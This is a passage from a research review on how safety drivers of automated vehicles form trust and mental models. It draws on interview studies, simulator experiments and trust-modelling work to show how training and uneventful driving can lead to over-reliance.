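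Ben has the same 200 clean encounters on the road, but he also trained in a simulator where the car handled 5,000 encounters perfectly, and he counts these as if they were real. His estimate is 1/5,202, or about 0.02 per cent, which is five times too low. He reasons as Ana did, and his only mistake is to treat the simulator as evidence about the car. He would make much the same mistake if he counted 5,000 encounters with an older and better version of the software.

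### From an estimate to a decision to watch

A low estimate matters only if it changes what the driver does. Suppose that every missed failure leads to a crash, and that each driver considers the effort of watching closely through one encounter to be 0.05 per cent as bad as a crash. If drivers watch closely whenever the expected harm from missing a failure outweighs this effort, they will do so when their estimated failure rate is above 0.05 per cent. The true rate is 0.1 per cent, so both drivers should watch.

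| Driver | Encounters counted | Failures seen | Estimated failure rate | Watches closely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 200 | 0 | 0.50% | Yes |
| Ana | 200 | 1 | 0.99% | Yes |
| Ben | 5,200 | 0 | 0.02% | No |
| Ben | 5,200 | 1 | 0.04% | No |
| Ben | 5,200 | 2 | 0.06% | Yes |

Ben stops watching, and a single failure on the road would not change his mind, because it would double his estimate but leave it below the threshold. He would still reach the point where he stops watching even if he counted each simulated encounter as only 0.36 of a real one.

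Uneventful driving can produce the same result without a simulator. Ana's estimate falls to the threshold after 1,998 clean encounters, and about 14 per cent of drivers would get that far without seeing a failure. These drivers would have followed the formula correctly but been unlucky in what they saw.

Lee and See discuss Moray's proposal that operators who check automation only now and then may be monitoring it optimally, because they weigh the attention that checking takes against the probability of a failure. On this view, an operator who misses an occasional failure has not necessarily been complacent.

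But the result depends heavily on how much the effort of watching is assumed to matter. If watching closely counted for less than about 0.019 per cent as much as a crash, Ben would watch too. When the crash could kill someone, a few seconds of effort should count for far less than that, so a safety driver ought to watch whatever risk they estimate. The model is more plausible as an explanation of why drivers are tempted not to watch, since they bear the effort immediately, while the harm is unlikely and would fall mostly on someone else.

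### What the model leaves out

Ana and Ben treat all encounters alike, so their trust has no specificity. If all the car's failures happen with midblock pedestrians, as in the earlier example, Ana's estimate of 0.5 per cent is ten times too low for those pedestrians, even though it is too high overall. She would do better to count those encounters separately. She has probably had only about four, and four without a failure give an estimate of one in six. A driver who notices how little they have seen of a particular situation has good reason to be careful in it.

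The uniform prior is also unrealistic, because under it Ana initially expects the car to fail half the time. Real recruits arrive with dispositional trust and initial learned trust. A recruit who already feels sure that failures are rare stops watching after fewer clean drives.

Real people do not give every encounter equal weight either. Lee and See report that trust in an automated system tends to depend mostly on its worst behaviour, so one frightening failure might reduce Ben's trust much more than the formula predicts. On the other hand, the formula assumes that he notices every failure, which becomes less likely once he watches less.

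The largest omission is that a real driver may mean to watch and still lose concentration, whereas Ana and Ben always give as much attention as they choose to. Lee and See also list expected effort and biases in favour of automation among the influences on reliance.

### Measuring trust and mental models

To find out whether a driver resembles Ana or Ben, a researcher has to measure what the driver believes, usually by asking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has a *Pre-Drive Questionnaire* for people about to take part in a driving study, with separate parts for trust and for the mental model.

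In the trust part, participants rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, including that the system is deceptive, that it is dependable and that they can trust it. These statements concern the system as a whole, so participants can't show that they trust the car at marked crossings but not elsewhere.

The mental model part is more specific, with 34 statements that participants mark as true or false. One is that the system may not detect a pedestrian who suddenly crosses in front, and another is that it will notify the driver when they need to resume control. Answers to the second would show whether a safety driver wrongly expects a warning before every failure.

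Participants also rate their confidence in each answer, from none to high. These ratings help separate people who firmly hold a false belief from people who are guessing and may still keep a foot over the brake to be safe. For a prototype, however, a company can score only answers about limitations it has discovered.

Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour, such as where a driver looks. Hergeth and colleagues found that the more people trusted an automated car, the less often they checked on it while busy with another task. Liu and Hiraoka propose watching the driver's foot, for example in a car whose adaptive cruise control cannot bring it to a complete stop. When the vehicle ahead slows down, a camera could record whether the driver moves a foot towards the brake before the system reaches its lowest working speed. A foot that stays still suggests that the driver expects the car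 to stop by itself.

Takeover times are harder to interpret when the automation fails silently. In many experiments the car issues a takeover request, and researchers can time the driver's response from that moment. After a silent failure there is no request, so they have to choose another starting point, such as when a pedestrian became visible or when a careful driver would have braked. The same response may look slow when timed from one of these points and prompt when timed from the other.

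Liu and Hiraoka suggest that drivers can also judge their own trust afterwards, by comparing what they expected with what the car did. A supervisor could ask drivers to make this comparison after each takeover. Their answers would depend on memory, and perhaps on whether they feared punishment for admitting a mistake.

### Where the measures disagree

A high score on a trust questionnaire does not always mean that a person will miss more failures. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability was constant. People who scored high on a scale of potential complacency detected 53.4 per cent of failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people with low scores. Lee and See suggest, as an idea for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do. The result is a reason not to screen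 safety drivers with a personality questionnaire.

Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) found another disagreement in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They showed 42 university students computer-made videos of an automated car meeting hazards such as a broken-down truck. In each of three sessions, a student first watched ten videos in which the car either always succeeded, which was meant to produce over-trust, or always failed, which was meant to produce under-trust. The student then watched twenty more videos, in which the car failed one, four or six times depending on the session.

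Each video paused for nine seconds before the car reacted, and the student said whether they would like to take over. After seeing what the car did, they could change their answer. Starting after the first ten videos, they also rated their trust on six items.

Trust ratings followed the car's accuracy. Students' average ratings were between 1.6 and 1.8 out of 7 just after they had seen ten failures, and between 3.3 and 3.9 one video later. By the later videos, the overall ratings no longer depended significantly on how the session had begun. Takeover choices still depended on how the session had begun, and did not vary significantly with accuracy. Students who had started with ten successes agreed with the car more often and changed their minds less.

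If safety drivers are similar, a driver could rate a new software version sensibly at the end of a shift and still make decisions on the road that reflect earlier, better drives. Ratings can also persist. In a study by Schwarz and colleagues, cited by Ayoub and colleagues, people whose first automated drive had no takeover requests did not rate their trust lower when requests came in the second.

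This result calls for caution, partly because nobody in the study was driving. Students made their choices before they saw the outcome and gave their ratings after it, and Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain the difference. Their agreement score also compares the student's choice with whether the car was about to fail, so it partly measures how well students predicted failures. All the failures took place in bad weather, which may have made them easier to predict. The two kinds of measure also agreed in part, since answers to the most direct item, "I trust the automation in this situation", did depend on the first ten videos.

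Even so, a company that wants to know about its drivers' trust should not rely on one measure.

### Predicting reliance

Some researchers have tried to predict reliance mathematically. In early work by Lee and Moray, summarised by Lee and See, a fault affected trust most strongly at first, and the effect then faded exponentially. An equation of this kind accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. Unlike the counting model, the equation gives trust a kind of inertia.

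*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) applies a similar equation to driving. Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 drove through a simulated city in a Level 3 car and could freely switch the automation on or off. Construction zones made parts of the route harder. The simulation paused at some red lights and stop signs, and participants rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

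The model calculates each person's trust one second at a time:

*T*(next) = *a* × *T*(now) + *b* × *d* + *c*

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, *a* is how much trust persists from one second to the next, *b* is the effect of the construction zone, and *c* is a constant drift. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. Each person has a threshold for each of the three quantities. In the model, a person uses the automation if their trust or workload is above its threshold, or if their perceived risk is below its threshold. This gives 12 numbers to estimate for each person.

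For 13 of the 16 participants, the fitted model was right more than 80 per cent of the time about whether the automation was on. Trust and perceived risk accounted for most of the switching, and workload contributed for only one participant. Jeevanandam and Jain think workload mattered little because participants only had to drive and monitor. Trust changed more slowly than perceived risk. In construction zones, trust typically fell while perceived risk and workload rose.

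Fitting past behaviour is easier than predicting new behaviour. For the seven participants whom the model described best, Jeevanandam and Jain estimated its parameters from the first half of each drive and tested it on the second half. Accuracy exceeded 80 per cent for four people. For the other three it was 67, 41 and 36 per cent, the last two worse than a coin toss. Two participants' perfect scores in the full data were also easy to achieve, because the model predicted no switching and they did none.

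People may differ too much for one set of numbers to fit everyone. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people do a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector and sorted them into three types by how their trust changed. They also examined whether a survey of personal characteristics could predict a person's type. Such a survey might help a company decide whose trust to check more often, but the surveillance task is quite different from supervising a test car.

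Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that a car could use such predictions to give an over-trusting driver earlier notice of a takeover. This would not help with a silent failure. The automation in their experiment never failed, although participants did not know this in advance, so the results do not show how an error affects trust.

Jeevanandam and Jain define reliance as having the automation switched on, but safety drivers have it on for much of a shift because that is their job. A model could therefore predict their reliance perfectly without showing whether they were watching the road.

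## What safety drivers are taught about the system's limits

Applicants for safety driver jobs already have beliefs about what automated cars can do, even if they have never sat in one. Training is their employer's first chance to correct these beliefs. The main studies of what safety drivers learn rely on interviews, while the experiments on telling people about a system's limits use ordinary drivers.

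### From recruitment to the road

The 26 Chinese safety drivers interviewed by Chu and colleagues had driven professionally for an average of 6.8 years. Many had driven taxis or worked for ride-hailing platforms, and 24 of the 26 had no technical background. Their companies wanted experience, quick reactions and good driving habits.

Training lasted weeks or months and began with theory. Recruits learned the basics of automated driving, how to take and return control, what to look out for while supervising, and what to do after an accident. They then practised with a coach or senior driver, first at a proving ground and later on busy city streets. Exams covered both theory and practice but concentrated on responsiveness and driving behaviour. One driver sat three exams and said that about half of his group failed. A recruit could therefore pass a demanding course without knowing in detail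 what the software could not do.

Chu and colleagues describe three stages in which drivers form their view of the car. In the preparatory stage, before they are hired, drivers rely on news reports and social media, which are often wrong. Some arrive afraid of the technology and others in awe of it.

In the initial stage, drivers quickly correct these impressions through training and first contact with the car, whether they expected too little of it or too much. One driver was scared to get in, but the car exceeded his expectations within days. Another had believed what he saw on television, but found during training that he could not relax and let the car drive.

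During the regular stage, which lasts for the rest of the job, drivers base their beliefs more on their own practice than on what the company tells them. One driver said it had taken him about a year to get to know the car.

According to Chu and colleagues, drivers' mental models of the car's capabilities become more accurate during this last stage. The interviews are weak evidence for this, because nobody compared what the drivers believed with what the cars could do. Chu and colleagues also report that drivers usually had some misunderstandings about the system.

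### Learning by being startled

Many of the drivers said classroom teaching had done little to improve their mental models. They found theory hard to apply on the road, especially in an emergency. The driver whose company had warned him that radar often misses low objects said he remembered the lesson because one had startled him. Others also preferred to learn the car's limits by trial and error.

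Drivers who learn the system's limitations by being startled by them have to take real risks to gain the experience, which Chu and colleagues consider a drawback. What they learn is also incomplete, because they discover only the limitations that happen to appear on their shifts. They may first encounter a rare but deadly one when they need to prevent a crash.

Drivers filled some of the gaps by talking to colleagues and engineers. One made a point of befriending engineers who were willing to explain things. Another said the engineers' explanations were brief and left him with only a superficial understanding. Asking questions could also feel risky, so mistaken beliefs could go uncorrected. One driver avoided taking simple problems to a manager for fear of seeming incompetent, and another kept his theories about faults to himself until he was certain.

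When the researchers asked how the cars worked, most drivers talked about hardware, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). If something went wrong, they suspected the hardware first and the software second. A driver who thinks mainly about sensors has reason to be careful in fog, but may not expect that in clear weather the car could detect a pedestrian and still misjudge where that person is going.

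### When an update makes knowledge obsolete

Drivers said that once they were no longer novices, their companies paid less attention to whether they understood the car correctly. They received too little further training and assessment, and it often came late, even though the car kept changing. If a developer released new software every month, the driver who needed a year to get to know his car would have supervised a dozen versions in that time.

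A software update can make a driver's correct beliefs about the car wrong. The driver may keep taking over in situations the car can now handle or, more dangerously, keep relying on an ability the car has lost. The car looks the same after the update, so its appearance doesn't alert the driver to either change.

Some drivers responded to unpredictable updates by watching more closely. A driver who knows little about a new version can therefore still supervise it well, as long as they realise how little they know. The danger is greater when an update seems minor and the driver assumes nothing important has changed.

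### What the drivers said about their attention

Few of the 26 drivers said that their attention declined while they supervised the car, even over long periods. Some said it increased. Chu and colleagues suggest several reasons. The drivers took regular breaks and typically drove for no more than an hour at a time. They worked on city streets, where something was usually happening. They could also be hurt or lose their jobs if the car crashed.

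Most of the drivers also did not seem to over-trust their cars. In a risky situation, 21 of the 26 preferred to take control even if the car's decision might be right. One driver admitted that when the road was empty, he occasionally let the car behave strangely to see what it would do, though he knew he should not. He delayed these takeovers out of curiosity, so a better understanding of the car's limits might not have made him take over sooner.

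Chu and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have been reluctant to admit lapses. They also recruited participants partly through personal contacts and referrals, and did not record where anyone looked while driving. What drivers said about their attention may therefore differ from how well they watched.

### Six bus drivers in Oxfordshire

British bus drivers gave a similar account after much shorter training. In *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (2024), Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst report interviews with six safety operators of an automated minibus and with the person who trained them. The minibus, a Level 4 prototype, carried passengers in 2023, first for five weeks around a business park at up to 20 mph, and later for seven weeks on a longer route to Didcot Parkway station that included a 40 mph section.

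The six operators had driven buses for 4 to 16 years. Their special training took less than two days. They first tried the minibus on an off-road track, then spent a morning in a classroom, then practised on the route. The track and route sessions together lasted six or seven hours, so each operator had about an hour at the wheel if they shared the time equally.

The trainer put the track session first so that the classroom material would mean more to the operators. In class, they learned where the sensors were, what to expect at different kinds of crossing and junction, and which driving tasks the system would not attempt. The rule was to take back control if in doubt. There was no formal test, but each operator had to complete at least two laps of the route.

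At first, the operators were nervous and took over "for every small reason". All six came to trust the bus more and made fewer safety-related interventions. This change was partly justified because engineers were fixing faults throughout the trial, including some the operators had reported.

However, the operators' accounts show how experience can delay a takeover. One said that the operators had always taken control when the bus seemed about to hit the kerb, but when he held back in the last week of the first service, the bus did not touch it. During the second service, an operator watched the bus mount the kerb at a roundabout and did not take over immediately. He knew that the bus could run close to the kerb, but he expected it to correct itself, as it usually did.

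Flower and colleagues write that the operators kept the bus on a "looser leash" as the trial went on. They warn that someone who trusts the system too little during selection and training may trust it too much later. A company that measures trust only at the end of training would miss this change.

One bad experience could have the opposite effect. On the first day, the bus crept forward at a T-junction and the operator had to take control. He was still nervous about that junction months later, during the second service. His distrust was specific to that place, much as the Chinese driver remembered low objects.

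The operators disagreed about what the system could do, and Flower and colleagues recommend that training make its abilities clearer. One operator said that people make mistakes at red lights but the machine does not. He was right in a narrow sense, because during the first service the bus stopped at both red and green lights. It could not tell them apart, so the operator had to override it when the light was green. A person who saw the bus stop at red lights could easily think it was able to read them.

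During the first service, staff from the company that built the automated system were on the bus most days, and operators found it very helpful to talk to them about the system's limits. The Chinese drivers had to seek out such conversations themselves.

None of the six drivers reported boredom or difficulty concentrating, but they had plenty to do. Three said they took over two to four times on each 12-minute lap of the business park, in addition to the places where they always had to drive manually. They were also proud of the project and keen to continue. Flower and colleagues did not measure takeover times or eye movements, so they could not check these reports against behaviour.

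### Experiments on telling people about limits

The effects of experience and teaching are hard to separate in these interviews, because drivers learned from both while the vehicles changed. In an experiment, researchers can keep the system the same and vary what people know about it.

For *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (2018), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues recruited 56 people for a simulator study, and 48 completed it. Each rode twice through a university campus in a Level 4 car, sitting in the passenger seat with an emergency stop button. Each full ride lasted about ten minutes and included five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction. One version of the car could handle one of the five hazards, and the other could handle four. Participants earned points for time in automated mode and for necessary stops. They lost points for needless stops and many more for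 a crash, which also ended the ride.

Between rides, 33 participants heard a briefing on what their car could not do and why. The other 15 received no briefing and switched from one version of the car to the other.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by the American motoring organisation AAA, studied 78 experienced drivers using adaptive cruise control in a simulator at the University of Iowa (*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, 2020). All of them learned how to operate the cruise control, but only half received detailed information about its functions and limits. Both groups then encountered situations it might not handle, including a slow motorcycle, roadworks and a vehicle to one side of the lane.

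In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues tested messages that appear during the drive. Their 48 participants had never used automation of Level 2 or above. After a training video, each completed two simulated motorway drives at Level 3 and two at Level 4. For half of the participants, an icon on the instrument panel turned yellow and flashed, with a beep, when the system met a limitation such as worn lane markings. For the others, the icon stayed green.

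| Comparison | Trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Khastgir and colleagues: less capable car, before and after briefing (21 people) | Rose from 32.4 to 65.4 out of 100 | Crashes fell from 21 to 8; needless stops rose from 0.5 to 2.7 per person |
| Khastgir and colleagues: more capable car, before and after briefing (12 people) | Rose from 54.2 to 70.5 out of 100 | No significant change in crashes or needless stops |
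| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety: detailed or basic instruction (39 people in each group) | No result reported | Better-informed drivers switched off the cruise control sooner when it did not respond, and kept larger gaps |
| Manser and colleagues: with or without limitation messages (48 people) | No difference | Takeover results held back for a later publication |

### Effects on trust

In Khastgir and colleagues' experiment, people trusted a car more after hearing what it could not do, perhaps because its failures became predictable. The researchers call telling drivers about a system's safety limits "informed safety", and argue that it helps them trust the system the right amount.

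The results only partly support this. After the briefing, people trusted the two cars almost equally, although one could handle four of the five hazards and the other could handle only one. Lee and See would say this trust had poor resolution.

The wording of the question may explain some of this. Participants rated whether the car would do what it was supposed to do, "as advertised". Someone who has just learned that a car detects objects poorly in fog might give it a high rating because it performs as described. A safety driver who gives a high rating for this reason may still be ready to brake.

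In Manser and colleagues' study, average trust fell slightly, from 3.73 out of 7 before any instruction to 3.41 after the last drive. It fell between the first and second Level 3 drives but not between the two Level 4 drives. The Level 3 car behaved worse, and at the end of its second drive it failed to follow a bend and went straight on until the driver took over. The car's behavior appears to have affected participants' trust more than the messages did.

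### Effects on watching and intervening

All 21 people in the less capable car crashed on their first ride, but only 8 crashed on the second, after the briefing. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the second ride contained the same kinds of hazard as the first. The group without a briefing could have shown how much practice helps, but Khastgir and colleagues report only its trust ratings. The rise in needless stops is also hard to interpret, because every first ride in this car ended early in a crash, which left people less time to stop it needlessly.

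Most of the crashes happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all. So some of those who crashed after the briefing may have known that the car could fail but waited too long to see whether it would.

The cruise control experiment provides stronger evidence that knowledge changes behaviour. Drivers given detailed instruction scored 93 per cent on a test of their mental models, and the others scored 66 per cent. When the cruise control did not respond to a hazard, the drivers with detailed instruction switched it off sooner. They were also more likely to switch it off for the motorcycle, but not for the roadworks or the offset vehicle. Collisions were rare, but the less informed drivers had more of them.

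These hazards are a useful comparison for safety drivers because the cruise control kept running, as an ADS does in a silent failure. However, the researchers also grouped drivers by their previous experience with cruise control, so some of the difference may come from experience rather than the lesson.

The better-informed drivers were also more likely to switch off the cruise control when it was already slowing for a vehicle ahead. Knowing about limits may lead to some needless takeovers, a minor drawback for a test team if the knowledge also prevents collisions.

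Another simulator paper on 78 drivers, *Advanced vehicle technology*, found that those with more accurate mental models of adaptive cruise control looked at the road ahead more often during normal driving early in the session. This supports the link between what drivers believe and how closely they watch, but the effect may not last through months of test driving.

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed 39 people for six months after they bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Thirty of them then drove in a simulator, where their knowledge scores did not predict how they responded to difficult situations.

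The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) reports that the link between knowledge and performance reappeared when the researchers compared these owners with the well-informed and poorly informed groups from the 2020 experiment. Large differences in knowledge may therefore affect performance, while the effects of small ones are hard to detect, especially with only 30 drivers. A company should not assume that a driver who scores a few points higher on a written test will intervene sooner.

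### Which kinds of information help

Learning to operate a system does not teach people where it will fail. In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) lent a Tesla to ten commuters for a working week. The drivers had two training sessions on the controls and had to show that they could use them. They also had the manual, which described the limits of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance. They were to use Autopilot only on a divided highway.

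Afterwards, the researchers interviewed nine of them about situations that the training had not covered and most had not met. Eight knew not to use Autopilot on ice, but only two knew that the car would not respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights, and four believed that it could deal with all three. One driver wrongly thought the car could probably detect ice and switch off its own steering.

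In their briefing, Khastgir and colleagues explained the reasons behind the system's limits. They said that the car's cheap camera recognised objects less well in poor visibility, rather than only that the car did not work in fog. They then mentioned rain, snow and bright light, and described a crash in which a Tesla failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. They wanted people to be able to work out other risky situations for themselves. Safety drivers need this ability because no instructor can list every situation a test car will meet.

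Manser and colleagues' yellow icon gave much less information. It showed that something was limiting the system, but not what was wrong or what might happen next. The messages helped participants answer questions about the motorcycle but did not improve their overall understanding.

The instruction before the drives worked better, raising average scores from 43.5 to 60.7 per cent. But about half of this gain came from three questions about using the system, such as how to turn it on and off. A driver could improve a lot on such a test without learning much more about when to take over.

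These results suggest that specific examples with reasons work better than general warnings, but none of the experiments compared the two directly. Timing may also have mattered, because the briefing came before the ride and the icon appeared during it.

More detail during the drive can also have drawbacks, since reading an explanation takes the driver's eyes off the road. Mukherjee and colleagues cite research in which very specific explanations of a car's actions revealed its errors and made people more anxious, without making them feel safer. This is a drawback for a private owner, but some anxiety may help a safety driver if it leads to closer watching. Flower and colleagues also thought that some nervousness might have suited their bus operators.

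### How limitations fade from memory

Teaching a limitation once may not be enough. In 2013, Beggiato and Krems studied how initial information about adaptive cruise control affects drivers' mental models, trust and acceptance. Carney and colleagues cite the study among several in which experience brought people's beliefs closer to reality, whatever they had believed at first. Khastgir and colleagues also conclude from it that people who start with wrong information need extra mental effort to correct it.

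Experience can also weaken correct beliefs. In *Understanding Lane-Keeping Assist*, Sullivan and Flannagan cite the 2013 study and later work by Beggiato and others as evidence that drivers are unlikely to remember a system's exceptions unless they encounter them. In the later study, which Carney and colleagues summarise, 15 people who were new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. They learned most on the first drive, and their understanding levelled off after the fifth, at about 115 miles. They were less aware of limitations they had not experienced themselves.

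Sullivan and Flannagan found a similar gap among 32 people who each drove one of two cars for about an hour and a half once a week for five weeks. The owner's manuals said that the adaptive cruise control was limited in its ability to detect small vehicles, but drivers strongly agreed that it detected vehicles of all sizes. Their average rating was 4.5 out of 5, and this belief did not change over the five drives. Sullivan and Flannagan suspect that drivers watched the system follow many vehicles and concluded that it could detect anything ahead.

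The drivers did become more doubtful about some other functions. With each drive, they rated the lane-keeping system as slightly less suitable for roadworks, where lane markings may be poor.

The two cars also steered differently. One kept itself in the centre of the lane with constant small corrections, while the other intervened only near the edge. Drivers of the first car rated its cruise control as more suitable for curvy roads, by about one point out of five, even though the two cruise control systems were similar. The researchers suggest that visible steering may have raised confidence in the whole car. A safety driver who watches an ADS steer smoothly all day might similarly come to trust its pedestrian detection, even though smooth steering is not evidence that it detects pedestrians reliably.

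Uneventful driving may therefore make the car seem reliable and also let drivers forget what they were taught about its limits. Drivers are least likely to be reminded of rare limitations on the road, so companies most need to reteach those.

Drivers can learn something about limits on their own. The owners Carney and colleagues followed for six months improved mainly in their knowledge of what the cruise control could not do. But AAA (2022) reported that self-taught drivers still had gaps in their knowledge compared with trained drivers. Its announcement, republished by WRNJ Radio, also describes a small group who wrongly believed that their driving experience had made them experts. Experienced safety drivers could become similarly overconfident if their companies stop checking what they know.

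### From ordinary drivers to professionals

The people in these experiments were mostly new to the systems they used, and a mistake in a simulator could not injure anyone. Safety drivers have weeks of training, and many expect the car to fail. So the size of an effect in a simulator is a poor guide to its size in a test fleet. Trust ratings apply least well to safety drivers, especially ratings from passengers who had spent ten minutes in a simulated car with a stop button.

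The finding that knowledge speeds up intervention is more likely to apply to safety drivers. The less informed drivers in the cruise control experiment knew how to operate the system but had not learned its limits in detail. A safety driver is in much the same position after an update that introduces an unfamiliar fault. Years of experience with the controls would help that driver brake quickly after noticing the error, but would not help them predict where it will occur.

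Forgetting could be worse among professionals. Drivers' understanding levelled off after 115 miles, which a safety driver might cover in only a few shifts before continuing for months. But safety drivers work with unfinished systems, so they see more errors than most owners do and hear about others from colleagues. They may remember common faults better than owners but still forget the rare ones.

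The bus operators are the closest match to safety drivers in test cars, and their case casts doubt on the idea that teaching limits is enough. They were professionals who had learned the system's limits and could ask its engineers about them almost every day, yet they gave the bus more time to correct itself as the weeks passed. The operator at the roundabout already knew most of what a lesson about kerbs would have taught him, but he also needed to know how long he could safely wait before intervening.

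None of these studies tested what safety drivers knew about a particular software version and then recorded where they looked and when they took over. The case for teaching safety drivers about the system's limits therefore rests on simulator results from ordinary drivers and on what safety drivers say about themselves.

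## How simulator training can produce over-reliance

In a simulator, a company can show its safety drivers failures that it could not safely stage in traffic. Some of the Chinese drivers learned about their cars' limits when a near miss startled them, and a simulated pedestrian can startle a trainee without anyone getting hurt. But a trainee may also form false beliefs about the test car in a simulator, including that it needs little watching.

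### What simulator practice improves

In a simulator, an instructor can repeat a failure twenty times, change the weather and stop to discuss what went wrong. On the road, a driver might wait months to see the same failure once. Simulators are also cheap. Qiao, Loeb and colleagues note in *Drive Right* that demonstrating a real automated car takes time, money and an experienced supervisor.

Most of the research measures how quickly people respond to the car's signal to take over. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi divided 84 people (average age 24) into four equal groups. One group had no training. The others spent about an hour learning how a Level 3 car works and when it gives up control. One of these groups watched explanations and videos on a monitor. The other two practised takeovers in virtual-reality headsets, one with a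 game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

All four groups then drove in a larger simulator, where the car came to a blocked lane three times and gave a spoken warning ten seconds ahead each time. At the first blocked lane, the average time to take control was 4.6 seconds for the untrained group, 3.7 for the video group, 2.9 for the headset group that had used the controller, and 2.8 for the headset group that had used the wheel. These differences shrank as all the groups gained practice.

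*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) reached a similar result from 304 takeovers by 104 people. Participants who were familiar with automated vehicles and had experience switching between automated and manual driving were less likely to react dangerously slowly.

Practice therefore helps people take over once they know they must. Safety drivers usually have to notice the need to do so on their own, and some features of simulators could make them less likely to notice it.

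### A simulated car that drives better than the real one

A developer can connect driving software to a simulator in a way that hides the software's weaknesses. For example, the simulator may give the software the exact position of every pedestrian, so that it never has to detect them with a camera in low sun. A trainee who watches the simulated car yield every time may count this as evidence about the real car, as Ben did in the earlier example, even though the real car has not shown the same reliability.

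Instructors can produce the same effect through their choice of scenarios. Qiao and colleagues put 28 licensed drivers through five simulated situations, including one in which a pedestrian stepped out in rain and fog. Participants first drove each situation themselves, using a steering wheel and pedals, and then watched automated driving software handle it. In four of the five situations, the software was Apollo, a platform that the Chinese company Baidu developed for real vehicles.

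Thirteen of the 28 participants hit the pedestrian, and 12 hit a car that kept braking suddenly in front of them. The software avoided both collisions. Afterwards, the participants' average rating of the risk of automated vehicles fell from 5.2 to 3.9 out of 7. They also agreed somewhat more that such vehicles are free of error and perform consistently, but this change was not statistically significant.

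While preparing the scenarios, the researchers found situations the software consistently failed to handle. It could not cross the centre line to get around a stopped vehicle, push in front of other cars to make a turn, or find its way from some unmarked private areas onto a main road. They left these failures out because the demonstration was meant to educate and build trust. They also told participants that the same system ran on real vehicles and that the simulation reflected what could happen on the road.

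That was a reasonable way to reassure the public, but a safety driver who trained like this would learn nothing about where to expect trouble. A trainee who hits a pedestrian and then sees the software avoid the same one may later hesitate to override the software. The comparison was also unfair to the human drivers, who saw their car from behind and could not feel it move.

The study has no control group, and its participants did not supervise a car afterwards, so it shows a change in attitude, not over-reliance. A virtual-reality study with a similar aim and the same main title, *Drive Right* (2022), also found that trust rose and perceived risk fell among its 36 participants. According to its discussion section, the simulated driving software may not faithfully represent a real vehicle.

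Even a careful simulation can make an automated driving system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Qiao and colleagues cite work by Fremont and others, who ran an earlier version of Apollo through matching tests in a simulator and on a track. Of the tests that went safely in the simulator, 93.3 per cent also went safely on the track. A safety driver who relied on the simulated successes would therefore have been wrong about roughly one in 15 of those tests, which is often enough to matter. Of the tests that were unsafe in the simulator, only 62.5 per cent were unsafe on the track. These figures apply to the situations the researchers chose to stage, not to ordinary traffic.

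### Failures from a script

A simulator can only include failures that someone has thought of. Ebnali and colleagues taught three examples of critical takeovers and two of routine ones. A recruit who has dealt with every failure in a course may assume that there are no others, but nobody has yet found all of a prototype's limitations.

The choice of failures can also affect people's general opinion of automated cars. Before the public-road study in *On-Road Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Training* (2019), Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda gave a similar course to 60 people and tested them in a high-quality simulator. Participants' opinions of automated cars mostly improved, but they agreed slightly less than before that such cars could reduce accidents, though this drop was not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that three unplanned takeover requests in a short drive had made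 problems seem more common than they are.

They therefore changed the practice scenarios for the next course. Trainees now took over for roadworks and at the end of the motorway section, with a warning each time, and no longer had to avoid an obstacle. This makes sense for future car owners, who will mostly meet routine requests to take over. A course for safety drivers with the same scenarios would leave out the emergencies those drivers are there to handle.

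### Failures that always come with a warning

In many simulator experiments, a takeover begins with a sound or a message. Ansar and Farooq observe that research has concentrated on takeovers that the vehicle requests, and call for more work on those that drivers decide to make themselves. When an ADS fails silently, the driver has to decide to take over without a request.

A trainee who practises forty takeovers, each after a beep, may learn to expect a warning before every hazard. This trainee might still score well at the end of the course, since researchers usually start timing a takeover when the warning sounds. The test would not show that the trainee had stopped looking at the road between warnings.

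For *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (2026), Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues recruited 72 volunteers and analysed the results of 50, aged 19 to 39, whose simulator sessions had run properly. Each person took four drives of about five minutes in a Level 3 car that followed another vehicle at a safe distance until, at an unpredictable moment, it began to follow too closely. Drivers received a message to brake in two of the drives, but had to notice the shrinking gap without a warning in the other two.

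After each drive, participants rated how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decision and how trustworthy it was. The combined rating averaged 4.66 out of 7 with the warning and 3.90 without it. The gap was wider in light traffic, at 4.96 versus 3.89. The car made the same mistake in every drive, so the warning increased people's trust in a car that was driving badly.

A simulator that warns of every failure trains people under the condition in which they trust the car most, but a prototype on the road may fail without warning. Correa-Jullian and colleagues did not compare people trained with and without warnings. All their participants practised responding to a warning beforehand, without practising a silent failure.

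### Collisions that hurt nobody

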